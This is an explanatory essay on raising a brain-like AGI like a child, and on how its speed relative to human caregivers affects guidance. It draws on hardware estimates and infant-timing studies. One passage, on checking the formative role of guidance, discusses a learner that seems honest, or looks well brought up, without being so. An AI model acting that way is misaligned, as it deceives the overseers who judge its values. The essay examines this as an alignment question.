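# Raising an AI That Thinks Faster Than Its Human Caregivers

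## The idea of raising an AI like a child, and why speed complicates it

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system with general human-level ability that runs learning and motivation algorithms like those of the human brain. Some researchers propose making such a system safe in roughly the way that people become decent. They would give it human-like social drives, which are innate reward mechanisms (such as wanting approval) that make other people's reactions matter to it, and then have human caregivers raise it. This is called the upbringing approach, or developmental alignment. One difficulty is that, unlike a human child, the system might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than the people raising it.

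The comparison with children is about as old as AI research. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that engineers build a "child machine" and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. Drechsler and Plump (2026) recount in *Formal Raising* that he split the job into a "child programme" and an education process, and acknowledged that the teacher might not fully understand what went on inside the pupil. According to *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), alignment methods have been moving toward a caregiving relationship. Engineers first coded behavior by hand, then designed rewards, then had systems learn from demonstrations and later from people's preference judgments. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) borrows a schedule from parenting, with strong guidance first and then a gradual handover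 of decisions, one domain at a time.

Others have applied the idea to large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single "I" who reads, talks with a grandfather and moves from simple lessons to hard ones, with values present from the start. Speed hardly matters to that plan, because other language models would write the text in advance and nobody has to be present while the model learns. A brain-like AGI is different because it would keep learning from whatever happens to it, including what its caregivers do and how long they take.

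### Drives plus experience

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has done much of the thinking about how a brain-like AGI would develop desires. In *Two subsystems* (2026) he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain, starts out empty and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the innate drives. Its signals make food pleasant to a hungry person and a friend's contempt painful. The Learning Subsystem discovers which actions and thoughts lead to those signals, and adult desires grow out of what it learns. In machine terms, this is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and the drives are the reward function, which programmers can write.

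Nobody has built such a system, but people are trying. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits more than $1 billion over the coming decade to one attempt.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) singles out two drives for the programmers to write. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" is the same mechanism when the friend is thinking about the learner itself. Sympathy Reward leads to compassion, while Approval Reward leads to the wish to be liked and, with time, pride in being the sort of person others would admire. Byrnes wants both because sympathy alone could produce a machine that straps everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Pride, and the respect for norms and other people's preferences that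 comes with it, would discourage this. He would leave out the matching drives toward enemies, which make people enjoy a rival's pain or pick fights.

His proposal fits on one line, and he calls it somewhat oversimplified:

*suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values*

The first term is needed because experience alone is not enough. Byrnes points out that a rock raised in a loving family remains a rock. The World Economic Forum's *our children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) describes how Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, in the early 1930s and raised her alongside their baby son. Gua never learned to speak. Both infants had the same parents and household, so the difference came from the infants themselves.

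In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that training data and training procedure matter more than the design of the learner. He reasons that minds that work well are few and similar, and that any society able to cooperate on a large scale will have arrived at values much like ours. Byrnes replied in the comments by imagining a robot with the same loving family as any child. The robot searches the house for a chessboard, plays against itself for ten years, and learns chess. Byrnes added that children play with other children because they have a drive to play, so anyone who imagines an AI having a human-like childhood has already assumed human-like motives. Viteri agreed that the programmer must build something in, but thought a little would be enough.

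After that concession, the remaining disagreement is one of degree. Byrnes has the stronger argument on the main point, that a childhood needs a learner that responds to it as a child would. But the childhood still matters, since people with similar innate drives end up with different ideas of a good life when they grow up in very different cultures. Viteri is not optimistic about the timing either. He expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, because silicon is so much faster than brain tissue.

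### The case for rearing by people

David Jilk, Seth Herd and two co-authors made the most careful case for a human upbringing in a 2017 paper. They argued that reasoning about an AI as if it were a person, which safety researchers usually warn against, is both appropriate and necessary when the machine imitates the essential computations of human thought. They suggested that such a machine may need social drives to develop its mental abilities, and that the same drives give designers a target for making it friendly. They thought engineers would have to work out the human social instincts and install them before rearing the machine, since affection would not work without them.

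Jilk gives his reasons more bluntly in a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*. He argues that because nobody can prove an agent this complex to be safe, it makes sense to prefer the kind of mind people have the most experience with. Humanity has raised children for millennia and studied their development for a century, but has no experience with alien minds. An AGI raised in a caring home would also absorb human culture and might see itself as continuous with humanity. Jilk admits that its caregivers, like parents, could not know what goals it would have once it matured. One reader objected in the comments that even small errors in copying the human mind would greatly reduce safety, since a mind can be very close to human and still be deranged.

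In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Herd (2025) still endorses much of the 2017 paper's logic but no longer its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he says he only half endorsed at the time, as a compromise. In a comment under the post, he calls the framing inadequate for aligning even a fairly human-like AGI. He argues that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so the AGI probably won't have them, and that people who do have them behave well only within a particular social setting. He notes that ordinary people went along with slavery and genocide, partly out of self-interest and partly because refusing would have made their families suffer.

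The second reason is a bigger problem for raising an AI like a child, because better neuroscience would not remove it. A human child grows up among people who can keep up with it, argue with it and catch it in a lie. Relatedly, Byrnes warns that human social instincts have always come with growing up in a human body, in a human culture and "at human speed". He thinks being raised by a loving family would probably work if the AI's drives were right, but doubts it is necessary or practical, partly because of the time live interaction takes.

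### The speed ratio

The speed ratio, written *s*, is the subjective time that the learner lives through divided by the clock time that passes for its caregivers. Subjective time is time as counted by the learner's own thinking. A learner with *s* = 1 keeps pace with the people around it, and one with *s* = 1,000 gets through a thousand hours of thinking, noticing and wanting for every hour on the kitchen clock. At that ratio, ordinary events in a family look like this:

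| Event | Clock time (caregiver) | Subjective time (learner) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between turns in a conversation | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| A smile | 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| A night's sleep | 8 hours | 333 days |
| A day and a night | 24 hours | 2.7 years |
| An entire childhood | 6.6 days | 18 years |

A caregiver who started the job on a Monday morning would be finished by Sunday night. One who took a two-week vacation would come back to a learner 38 years older.

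The figure of 1,000 is a working assumption based on a rough comparison of computer chips with neurons, and researchers dispute it. The entries scale in proportion, so readers who find it too high can adjust them. At *s* = 100, the caregiver's night lasts 33 days for the learner, and the childhood takes about 66 days. At *s* = 10, the night lasts a little over three days, which is more like a parent's business trip than abandonment.

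Two quantities change with *s*, and it's easy to run them together. One is the delay before each response. Suppose the learner does something unkind and the caregiver frowns one second later. The learner has meanwhile lived through 17 minutes and has very likely moved on to other things. In general:

*subjective delay = s × clock delay*

The other quantity is the amount of human guidance in each year of the learner's life:

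*guidance per subjective year = guidance per clock year ÷ s*

A parent who gives a child eight hours of attention a day gives about 2,900 hours a year. With the same effort, that parent would give the fast learner just under three hours' worth of words and gestures per subjective year, or 53 hours' worth over the whole childhood. Caregivers working in shifts around the clock would raise the yearly figure to just under nine hours.

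The amount of guidance and the delay before it arrives can change independently. Adding a second caregiver could double the guidance, but the delay would stay the same because each caregiver still needs at least a fifth of a second to react. A chime that sounds the instant the learner acts would remove the delay without adding any human guidance.

Replaying a caregiver's speech faster would make it sound normal to the learner, but it would not shorten the wait for a response or increase the amount of speech. To a learner at *s* = 1,000, each word of live speech lasts several minutes. If engineers recorded the caregiver and replayed the recording a thousand times faster, the learner would hear a normal voice and see a normal smile. But the caregiver would still have to notice, decide and speak before there was anything to replay. An hour of recorded talk would fill one hour of the learner's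 time, and the next hour of talk would take about six weeks of the learner's time to record.

### What guidance is for

How much harm this does depends on what the guidance was supposed to achieve. Suppose a boy borrows his brother's bicycle without asking, and his father tells him that his brother needed it that morning and says he is disappointed. The boy learns that the bicycle was needed. He will also be slower to take it again, because his father's displeasure is unpleasant. If he loves his father, the remark may also change him more slowly and less visibly, as he comes to care a little more about what his brother wants and, in time, about being someone who asks first. The formative role of guidance is this last effect, on what the learner comes to want and whom they care about, beyond the correction of single acts.

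Research on teaching machines mostly concerns the first two jobs. *Raising AI*, a 2014 taxonomy by Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, lists nine ways to tutor an artificial learner. Some, such as demonstration, coaching and explanation, inform the learner, while extra rewards for good moves reinforce its behavior. The researchers tried most of the nine on a simple reward-driven program that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid or solve a small sliding puzzle, and the program reached perfect play in fewer steps. But the programmers had already fixed its goal, and tutoring only helped it reach that goal sooner. Reinforcement can also go wrong. In the paper's example, a chess pupil who earns too much credit for capturing pieces may pass up a certain win to capture more.

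There is less evidence on the formative role, and its advocates disagree about what it requires. Aydin and colleagues hold that empathy, trust and reciprocity come from taking part in social life rather than watching it, but the social life they give their model consists of scripted dialogues. The live caregiver has a clearer function in Byrnes's scheme, because Approval Reward depends on somebody thinking about the learner in particular, and a frown meant for someone else does not count. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* observes that members of a drug cartel also care about their operation, so forming a learner does not guarantee forming it well.

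The three jobs also differ in how a caregiver can tell whether they have succeeded. The caregiver can ask a question to check whether the learner has taken in a fact, and can watch it for a few days to see whether it has dropped a habit. The formative role is harder to check, because a learner that wants approval has reason to look well brought up. Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, since the listener's immediate reaction depends on how honest the learner seems. The main evidence of what the learner has come to care about is how it acts when it expects no reaction from anyone, and at *s* = 1,000 it spends most of its childhood in that situation.

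## How much faster than people an artificial learner could run

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind like ours but faster. He distinguishes it from collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds work together, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people could not manage at any speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, illustrates them with a better baker, who might bake a cake sooner, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

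Bostrom's simplest example of a fast mind is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In the same passage, which Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, the 10,000-fold mind watches a friend's dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for several hours while dismay slowly spreads through the friend's body. Several hours is too long for a drop of one meter, which takes 0.45 seconds, or about an hour and a quarter at that speed.

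These speeds are illustrations. An estimate would depend on how fast a real machine could run a brain-like mind.

### Byrnes's estimate

The working figure of 1,000 comes from a short calculation by Byrnes. A chip with a two-gigahertz clock can switch every half a nanosecond. Most operations in neurons seem to be accurate to about five milliseconds, though Byrnes calls this a low-confidence impression. On these figures, chips start with a ten-million-fold speed advantage.

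They can't keep all of it. The brain's billions of neurons work at the same time, while a chip has to do much of the equivalent work in turn. Byrnes supposes that engineers would be 10,000 times worse than the brain at spreading the work out, which leaves a thousand-fold speedup, or about 20 years of experience in a week:

*10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000*

The weak point is the assumed 10,000-fold loss, which nobody has measured. Byrnes chose the figure to look like a generous allowance. If the real loss were a million-fold, *s* would be 10. He says the true speedup could be much lower, or even higher.

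Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives some reasons to expect modest hardware needs. He estimates that 10 to 100 trillion signals cross the brain's synapses each second and counts one arithmetic operation for each. He would then divide by a large number, perhaps 100, because engineers would write the brain's learning algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. He doesn't calculate the 100, but he illustrates the savings with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about three megahertz. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful emulator run in real time on a three-gigahertz PC, while rougher emulators played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

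On this basis Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. That estimate covers running the finished system but not training it. It also doesn't show how fast a single learner could run. A data center has thousands of times more hardware than a gaming PC, but the extra hardware might only allow more learners to run at the same speed.

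### Clock speed is not thinking speed

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) argues against inferring an AI's thinking speed from its processor's clock speed. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose clocks tick about once a nanosecond, but Erdil points out that nothing useful finishes in one tick. On an A100, a GPU made by Nvidia, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. It takes about 100 microseconds when the chip is used efficiently.

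These delays add up because a language model works in layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Erdil takes a typical model to have about 100 layers with two multiplications in each. The time to produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, is then:

*200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds*

At 20 milliseconds per token, a model can generate 50 tokens a second for each user. The GPUs can serve many users at once, but they cannot start on a user's next token until the previous one is finished. Erdil concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. In the comments, he compared a language model writing about 20 words a second with a quick human typist managing one. By that comparison, the model writes about 20 times faster, a far smaller advantage than the ten-billion-fold one that computers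 have in multiplying numbers.

Erdil is right that we can learn very little about thought from the ten-million-fold clock ratio. His numbers are a weaker objection to Byrnes, whose figure was already 10,000 times lower than that ratio. To compare the two arguments, we can assume that one matrix multiplication does the work of one five-millisecond round of signaling between neurons, though nobody knows whether it does. An efficient multiplication would then be 50 times faster than the brain's step, and the quickest possible one about 1,100 times faster. On that assumption, an A100 could just reach *s* = 1,000, and 50 was closer to normal use.

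An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that better hardware could reach much higher speeds. He calculated that a model with a separate circuit for every connection in the network could run one to two million times faster than the brain. With 175 billion connections, it would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one high-end GPU. Erdil answered that a single chip big enough for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometers, and that light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer proposed using 10,000 smaller chips with optical links between them. He also conceded that nobody would build this hardware, because slower hardware shared among many users earns more from the same silicon. This is probably a stronger reason to doubt very high speeds than the physical limits, since it applies even where those speeds are physically possible.

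### One fast learner or a thousand copies

Jacob Cannell raises a different objection in *Brain Efficiency*, where he argues that the brain is slow because slowness saves energy. A machine built like a brain and running at a brain's speed would use about 10 watts. Power use rises in proportion to speed, so the same machine would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. In something the size of a head, 10 megawatts would produce temperatures well above that of the sun's surface. Ten kilowatts is manageable, so energy alone doesn't rule out *s* = 1,000.

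Memory limits how fast GPUs could run a brain-sized network. By Cannell's estimate, one GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for such a network at brain speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Running the network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs. At every step, each GPU would have to read through its share of the network's weights, the stored strengths of its connections, and this would limit the whole network to roughly human speed. The GPUs could use their spare arithmetic capacity to apply the same weights to other streams of thought. The result would be about 1,000 copies of one mind, each running at human speed (*s* = 1). A million GPUs would run a million copies, still at the same speed. Cannell therefore considers a thousand-fold speedup of a brain-sized model out of reach on GPUs in the near future, but a thousand parallel copies quite achievable.

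Cannell makes an exception for neuromorphic hardware, which combines memory and processing in the same place, as synapses do. He expects it to arrive after the first AGI. The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory is working toward a neuromorphic design with as many neurons as the human cortex. Its scientists estimate that the machine could run 250,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than a brain while using 10 kilowatts. Cannell's scaling implies that this speed would require 2.5 to 10 megawatts. Either the planned neurons do far less than real ones, or one of the two calculations is wrong by a factor of hundreds.

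Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about how much memory a brain-sized network needs. Cannell counts one four-bit weight for each of 100 trillion synapses, which comes to 50,000 gigabytes. Byrnes thinks those synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of incompressible learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. A running system would need more memory than that, but if Byrnes is even roughly right, the learner would not need 1,000 GPUs to run at all, and Cannell's bottleneck would largely disappear. The disagreement will probably last until someone builds a brain-like AGI.

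It matters a great deal for an upbringing whether the hardware is used to run a learner faster or to run more copies of it. Each arrangement in the table below produces 1,000 years of experience per clock year, and each learner has one caregiver for eight hours a day.

| Learners | Speed ratio of each | Subjective wait for a one-second response | Attention per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 2.9 hours |
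| 10 | 100 | 100 seconds | 29 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 10 seconds | 292 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 second | 2,920 hours |

A thousand learners at human speed can hold conversations without long subjective waits, and a frown reaches them while they still remember what they did. But they need 1,000 caregivers. Over 6.6 days those caregivers would put in about 52,600 hours, the same as one parent giving eight hours a day for 18 years, so parallel copies finish sooner but need just as much human labor.

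The copies' experiences also don't simply add up to one childhood. Cannell's 1,000 copies share a single set of weights, so the developers would have to merge whatever the copies learned. Byrnes thinks this could work reasonably well. Ten copies might each talk to a different person for an hour, and the combined changes might teach the AGI nearly as much as ten conversations in a row, especially if the topics differed. That is plausible for facts but less clear for lessons that depend on order. For example, a boy might break a promise on Monday and find on Thursday that his brother no longer trusts him. He has to experience both days to learn from this, and learning the value of trust may take several years of such weeks. In the last row of the table, no copy would have lived through more than one week before the merge.

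### Speeds in 2026

Erdil and Cannell wrote about hardware that is now several years old. Companies have made language models much faster. These models are the largest neural networks in wide use, though they are not brain-like AGIs.

In May 2026 the chipmaker Cerebras announced that it was running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens a second (VentureBeat, 2026), 23 times the speed of the median provider and nearly 20 times Erdil's limit of 50. The speed comes largely from removing the memory delays that Erdil and Cannell described. Each Cerebras chip is about the size of a dinner plate and has 44 gigabytes of memory right beside the processors, so the weights can stay there. About 20 machines hold the whole model. The system is also faster because it uses only 32 billion of the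 trillion weights to produce each token, and because it uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together.

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 981 tokens a second is roughly 736 words a second. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, so the model produces words about 290 times as fast.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware in August, up to 14 times its standard speed. That same month, Cerebras announced more than 4,400 tokens a second for its new CS-4 system, though with a much smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B (Nakamura, *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, 2026). By October, Chieng's *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (2026) gave a range of 1,000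 to more than 2,000 tokens a second for models with several trillion weights.

| Model and hardware (2026) | Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | 43 | 32 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | up to 560 | up to 225 |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 736 | 294 |
| Multi-trillion-weight models, Cerebras | 1,000 to 2,000+ | 750 to 1,500+ | 300 to 600+ |
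| GPT-OSS-120B, Cerebras CS-4 | 4,400+ | 3,300+ | 1,320+ |

GPUs have sped up too. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running on Nvidia chips, can generate tokens up to eight times faster in Ultrafast mode than in standard mode.

Chieng describes running Kimi K3, a model with about three trillion weights in 93 layers, on 59 of the dinner-plate chips. Each chip runs its share of the layers and passes the result to the next, until the last one produces a token. Each handover takes about two microseconds. While one chip works on one user's request, the chips before it can work on other users' requests. Each chip can also take requests in small groups. Smaller groups make every request faster, while larger groups get more total work out of the machine, so an operator can trade speed for copies on the same hardware.

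Customers pay extra for fast modes, but they also want a lot of work done at once. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, describes a November 2026 system that splits inference between GPUs and Cerebras chips and delivers five times more tokens per megawatt at the same speed as before. Someone raising an AI could use such a system to run more learners on the same amount of power, but each learner would run no faster.

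These machines weaken Cannell's objection but don't remove it. He was writing about GPUs, and chips that keep memory beside their processors are closer to the kind of hardware he exempted. But a network with a four-bit weight for each of the brain's synapses would fill more than 1,100 of the 44-gigabyte chips, compared with 59 for Kimi K3. A thousand-fold speedup at that size would take a very large and expensive machine. If the design is much more compact, as Byrnes expects, the 2026 speeds make *s* in the hundreds look reasonable on hardware grounds.

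### Writing fast and learning fast

The Kimi measurement alone does not justify setting *s* = 290. Speaking speed is a poor measure of how fast people think, since they can think of a great deal in the time it takes to say one sentence. Models also write out long private reasoning before they answer, so some of their output corresponds to thinking and some to talking.

The bigger problem is that the model isn't learning, however fast it writes. Its developers fixed its weights before they released it, and writing a million words doesn't change them. What it picks up from a user stays in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. For Kimi K2.6 that is 256,000 tokens. At 981 tokens a second, the model would fill the window with its own writing in under four and a half minutes, and then some of the text would have to be dropped.

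A brain-like AGI would change its own weights as it ran, which takes more computation than running a network with fixed weights. With the usual training method, learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one, because the system also has to work backward through the layers to find out which weights to adjust. A brain-like learner might use a method that needs less arithmetic, but it would still have to rewrite its memory constantly. It would also be hard to fit into Chieng's production line, which can serve many users at once because they all rely on the same unchanging weights. A learner whose weights changed with every experience would need the hardware to itself, or would have to share it with copies and merge the results. The published speeds are therefore best taken as a rough guide to how fast a large network can take one step after another. Nobody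 has yet measured how fast a network can learn from experience, which is what *s* counts.

### Waiting for the rest of the world

Even a learner that could think at *s* = 1,000 would not get everything done a thousand times faster. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a powerful AI that absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He argues that the outside world would still limit how fast it could work, because it takes time to grow cells, run experiments, and communicate with people.

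Nakamura gives the example of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who tracked down a fault in a graphics driver with an AI doing much of the diagnostic work. The fix was one line long, but finding it took 24 test versions and 18 restarts of the operating system. Faster token generation would not have shortened any of the restarts.

Suppose a job requires eight hours of thinking and two hours of waiting, so a person finishes it in ten hours. At *s* = 1,000, a learner does the thinking in 29 seconds but still has to wait two hours, so it finishes the job only about five times faster. For eight subjective hours of work, the learner also experiences 2,000 subjective hours of waiting, or about 83 days.

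An AI doing research can fill such gaps with other work. In an upbringing, the caregiver is the slow part, and time with the caregiver is the purpose. Byrnes notes that if a thousand-fold speedup were possible but training still required thousands of hours of live conversation, the conversation would take up most of the training time. If caregivers worked in shifts around the clock, five thousand hours of conversation would take about 208 days. The learner would experience about 570 years in that time unless somebody slowed it down or switched it off between sentences.

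## What timing does in human social learning

Henning and Striano's *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing* cites observations that parents generally respond to what a baby does within one or two seconds. For a learner at *s* = 1,000, that delay would last 17 to 33 minutes.

Nobody has raised an AI that thinks faster than its caregivers, so the evidence on late responses comes from children. Psychologists have delayed babies' rewards, replayed videos of their mothers and replaced live teachers with recorded ones to see what children still learn. Most of these experiments measured attention, simple acts or words, and very few measured what a child came to want or care about. They are therefore better evidence about informing and reinforcing a learner than about how guidance shapes what the learner values.

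### Rewards that come a few seconds late

Babies learn quickly when an action has an immediate result. The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier ran a ribbon from an infant's foot to a mobile above the crib, so the mobile turned whenever the infant kicked. Infants as young as two months began to kick more. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (2026) reports the same kind of learning in three-month-olds in Tajikistan, who spend long periods in a traditional cradle that restricts movement.

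The reward doesn't have to come from a person. In *Did I just do that?* (2021), Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues gave 30 infants aged about six and a half months a tablet that showed a colorful shape within 160 milliseconds of any sound they made. The shape kept moving for as long as the sound lasted and grew when the infant got louder. Another 30 infants each watched a recording of the display that one of the first group had produced, so the shapes appeared at moments unrelated to their own sounds. Within a single five-minute session, the infants who controlled the shapes learned to make more sounds.

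Delay makes it harder for infants to learn what their actions cause. In 1967, the psychologist John Watson proposed that infants need a result within about three seconds to connect it with what they did. W. Stuart Millar later tested infants between six and eight months old, who could set off lights and sounds by making a big arm movement to pull a cord tight. As Keren‐Portnoy and colleagues recount, the infants learned less well when the display came one or two seconds late, and didn't learn at all when it came three seconds late. Ramey and Ourth in 1971, and Millar and Watson in 1979, had also failed to teach infants with delayed rewards.

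The obvious explanation is that the baby forgets the action before the reward comes. Diamond (1990), in *The development and neural bases of higher cognitive functions*, placed Millar's report among studies of working memory, the short-lived memory that holds what a person is currently doing.

Other researchers have since taught infants across delays of three seconds or more. Reeve, Reeve and colleagues (1992) asked the parents of three infants, aged four to six months, to wait before responding to the infants' babbling and other sounds. Adult attention alone may make babies vocalize more, so in other periods the parents responded to anything the infant did except vocalize. The infants vocalized more when the delayed responses followed their sounds than when the responses followed other behavior.

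Reeve, Reeve and Poulson (1993) then worked with six infants aged two to six months, delaying the reward by three seconds in one experiment and five in another. The infants got no signal during the delay that a reward was coming. Both experiments succeeded, and the researchers disputed that infants' memories had caused the earlier failures. The procedure may matter as much as memory. A baby who babbles and then waits five seconds will probably kick, look around and suck on a fist, and the reward may strengthen any of these. The baby may need many more repetitions to learn that babbling brought the reward.

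The samples are very small, although each infant served as their own comparison. They show that some infants can learn across a five-second gap, but not that most do so easily. A brain-imaging experiment also suggests that babies can connect events this far apart. In *Anticipatory Cortical Activation Precedes Auditory Events in Sleeping Infants*, researchers played sleeping infants a cue and then, five seconds after the cue began, another sound. The infants' brains became active before the second sound.

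So three seconds is probably not a fixed limit of the infant mind. But even in the most favorable of these studies, the longest delay was five seconds, and in all of them researchers reinforced a single act that the baby could already perform and repeat many times in a few minutes. A caregiver who wants to discourage cruelty has fewer occasions to work with, and those occasions differ more from each other.

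### Live mothers and replayed mothers

In 1985, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen published an experiment in which babies between six and twelve weeks old interacted with their mothers over closed-circuit television. At first the picture was live. Then the researchers replayed the mother's behavior from a few minutes earlier. The babies became upset during the replay, which showed the same face making the same friendly expressions, but no longer in response to what the baby was doing.

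Critics pointed out that babies tend to get fussier as a session goes on, and the replay always came after the live period. Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Philippe Rochat and two colleagues tested two-month-olds in 1998 and found no reliable difference in how they responded to live and replayed mothers.

Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2‐month‐olds*, addressed the fussiness objection by adding a second live period after the replay. They also made the switches seamless and replayed stretches in which the mother was behaving well. During the replay, the ten two-month-olds smiled less, looked at their mothers less and frowned more. When the live picture returned, seven of the ten behaved more positively again, which tiredness could not explain.

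In *Behavioral responses to in and out of phase communication*, Stormark and Braarud alternated three live periods with two replays for mothers and their babies, aged two to three months. During the live periods, the babies looked longer at their mothers' faces than at everything else combined. In one replay, the babies watched old footage of their mothers and divided their attention evenly between the mothers' faces and other things. In the other, the babies saw their mothers live, but the mothers were watching old footage of the babies. The babies paid less attention to their mothers in this replay too. A live caregiver evidently holds less of a baby's attention when she is responding to something the baby did some time ago.

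A replay removes the connection between the baby's behavior and the mother's, whereas a slow caregiver still responds to the baby, but later. Henning and Striano tested the effect of delay alone. Mothers and babies interacted over video for four minutes, half of it live and half with the mother's picture and voice arriving one second late. The study included 34 babies at three months and 29 at six months. The babies looked at their mothers 57.9% of the time when the video was live and 41.9% of the time when it was delayed.

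However, the babies smiled and vocalized about as much in both conditions. When the researchers delayed the baby's picture instead, the mothers' behavior didn't measurably change. A one-second delay seems to reduce the baby's attention to the caregiver without making the exchange less enjoyable. Henning and Striano also cite earlier work in which how promptly a mother responded was unrelated to how warm and affectionate she was. Promptness and warmth may therefore contribute separately to an upbringing, and a slow caregiver could still provide some of the warmth.

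These studies come closer to the formative role than the conditioning experiments do, because they suggest that very young babies already want something from other people's responses. A replayed smile would not count for Byrnes's Approval Reward, because it is no longer a response to this baby at this moment. But we can infer very little from a frown during a two-minute replay about the values a child will have ten years later. Nobody has tested the long-term effect by keeping a child's caregivers out of step for years, because doing so would be unethical.

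### Learning sounds and words

The psychologist Michael Goldstein and his colleagues tested whether a mother's timing could change how her baby babbles. The babies were about eight months old, and each played with their mother for three ten-minute periods. In the middle period, half of the mothers had to show approval when their baby made a sound. The other 15 had to show approval when Goldstein gave them a cue, which was unrelated to the baby's sounds. According to the broadcaster KSL, he used the cues to make sure all the babies received the same amount of encouragement.

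The babies whose mothers responded to their sounds babbled more, and their babbling became more like speech. The change lasted after the middle period ended. The other babies' babbling didn't change. Since the mothers weren't allowed to talk during the middle period, the babies couldn't have been copying them. The well-timed approval reinforced sounds that the babies could already make.

Timing also affects how much babies learn from what an adult says. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe, 2022) describes an experiment with nine-month-olds. The babies produced more vowels when their mothers answered their babbling with vowels, and more consonant-vowel syllables when their mothers answered with words made of consonants and vowels. Babies who heard recordings of their mothers' responses out of step with their own babbling didn't pick up either pattern.

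A recording can influence vocal development if it plays at the right moment, at least in marmosets, which are small monkeys. *A mechanism for punctuating equilibria during mammalian vocal development* describes experiments in which loudspeakers answered infants with recordings of a parent's calls, and one twin got answers more often than the other. How often an infant got an answer affected its vocal development in the same way whether the calls came from a recording or a real parent.

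A well-known experiment on live teaching is harder to interpret. Young babies can distinguish the sounds of all languages, but between six and twelve months they lose much of this ability for languages they don't hear. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, gave nine-month-old American babies twelve 25-minute sessions with native speakers of Mandarin, who read to them and played with toys. A control group had similar sessions in English. The researchers then tested whether the babies could distinguish two Mandarin consonants that English doesn't have. The control group scored 56.7%. The babies who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the scores of babies raised in Taiwan.

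Other babies watched the same speakers and materials on DVD or listened to the audio alone. They heard about 50% more syllables than the babies in the live sessions, but they did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

Live teaching worked better, but this result doesn't show that timing was the reason. A live speaker is also three-dimensional, uses the baby's name and looks at the same toy as the baby. The babies in the live sessions also paid more attention, scoring about 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who watched the DVDs and 1.5 for those who only listened. That could explain why they learned more, although the babies who watched the DVDs learned no more than those who only listened, despite paying more attention.

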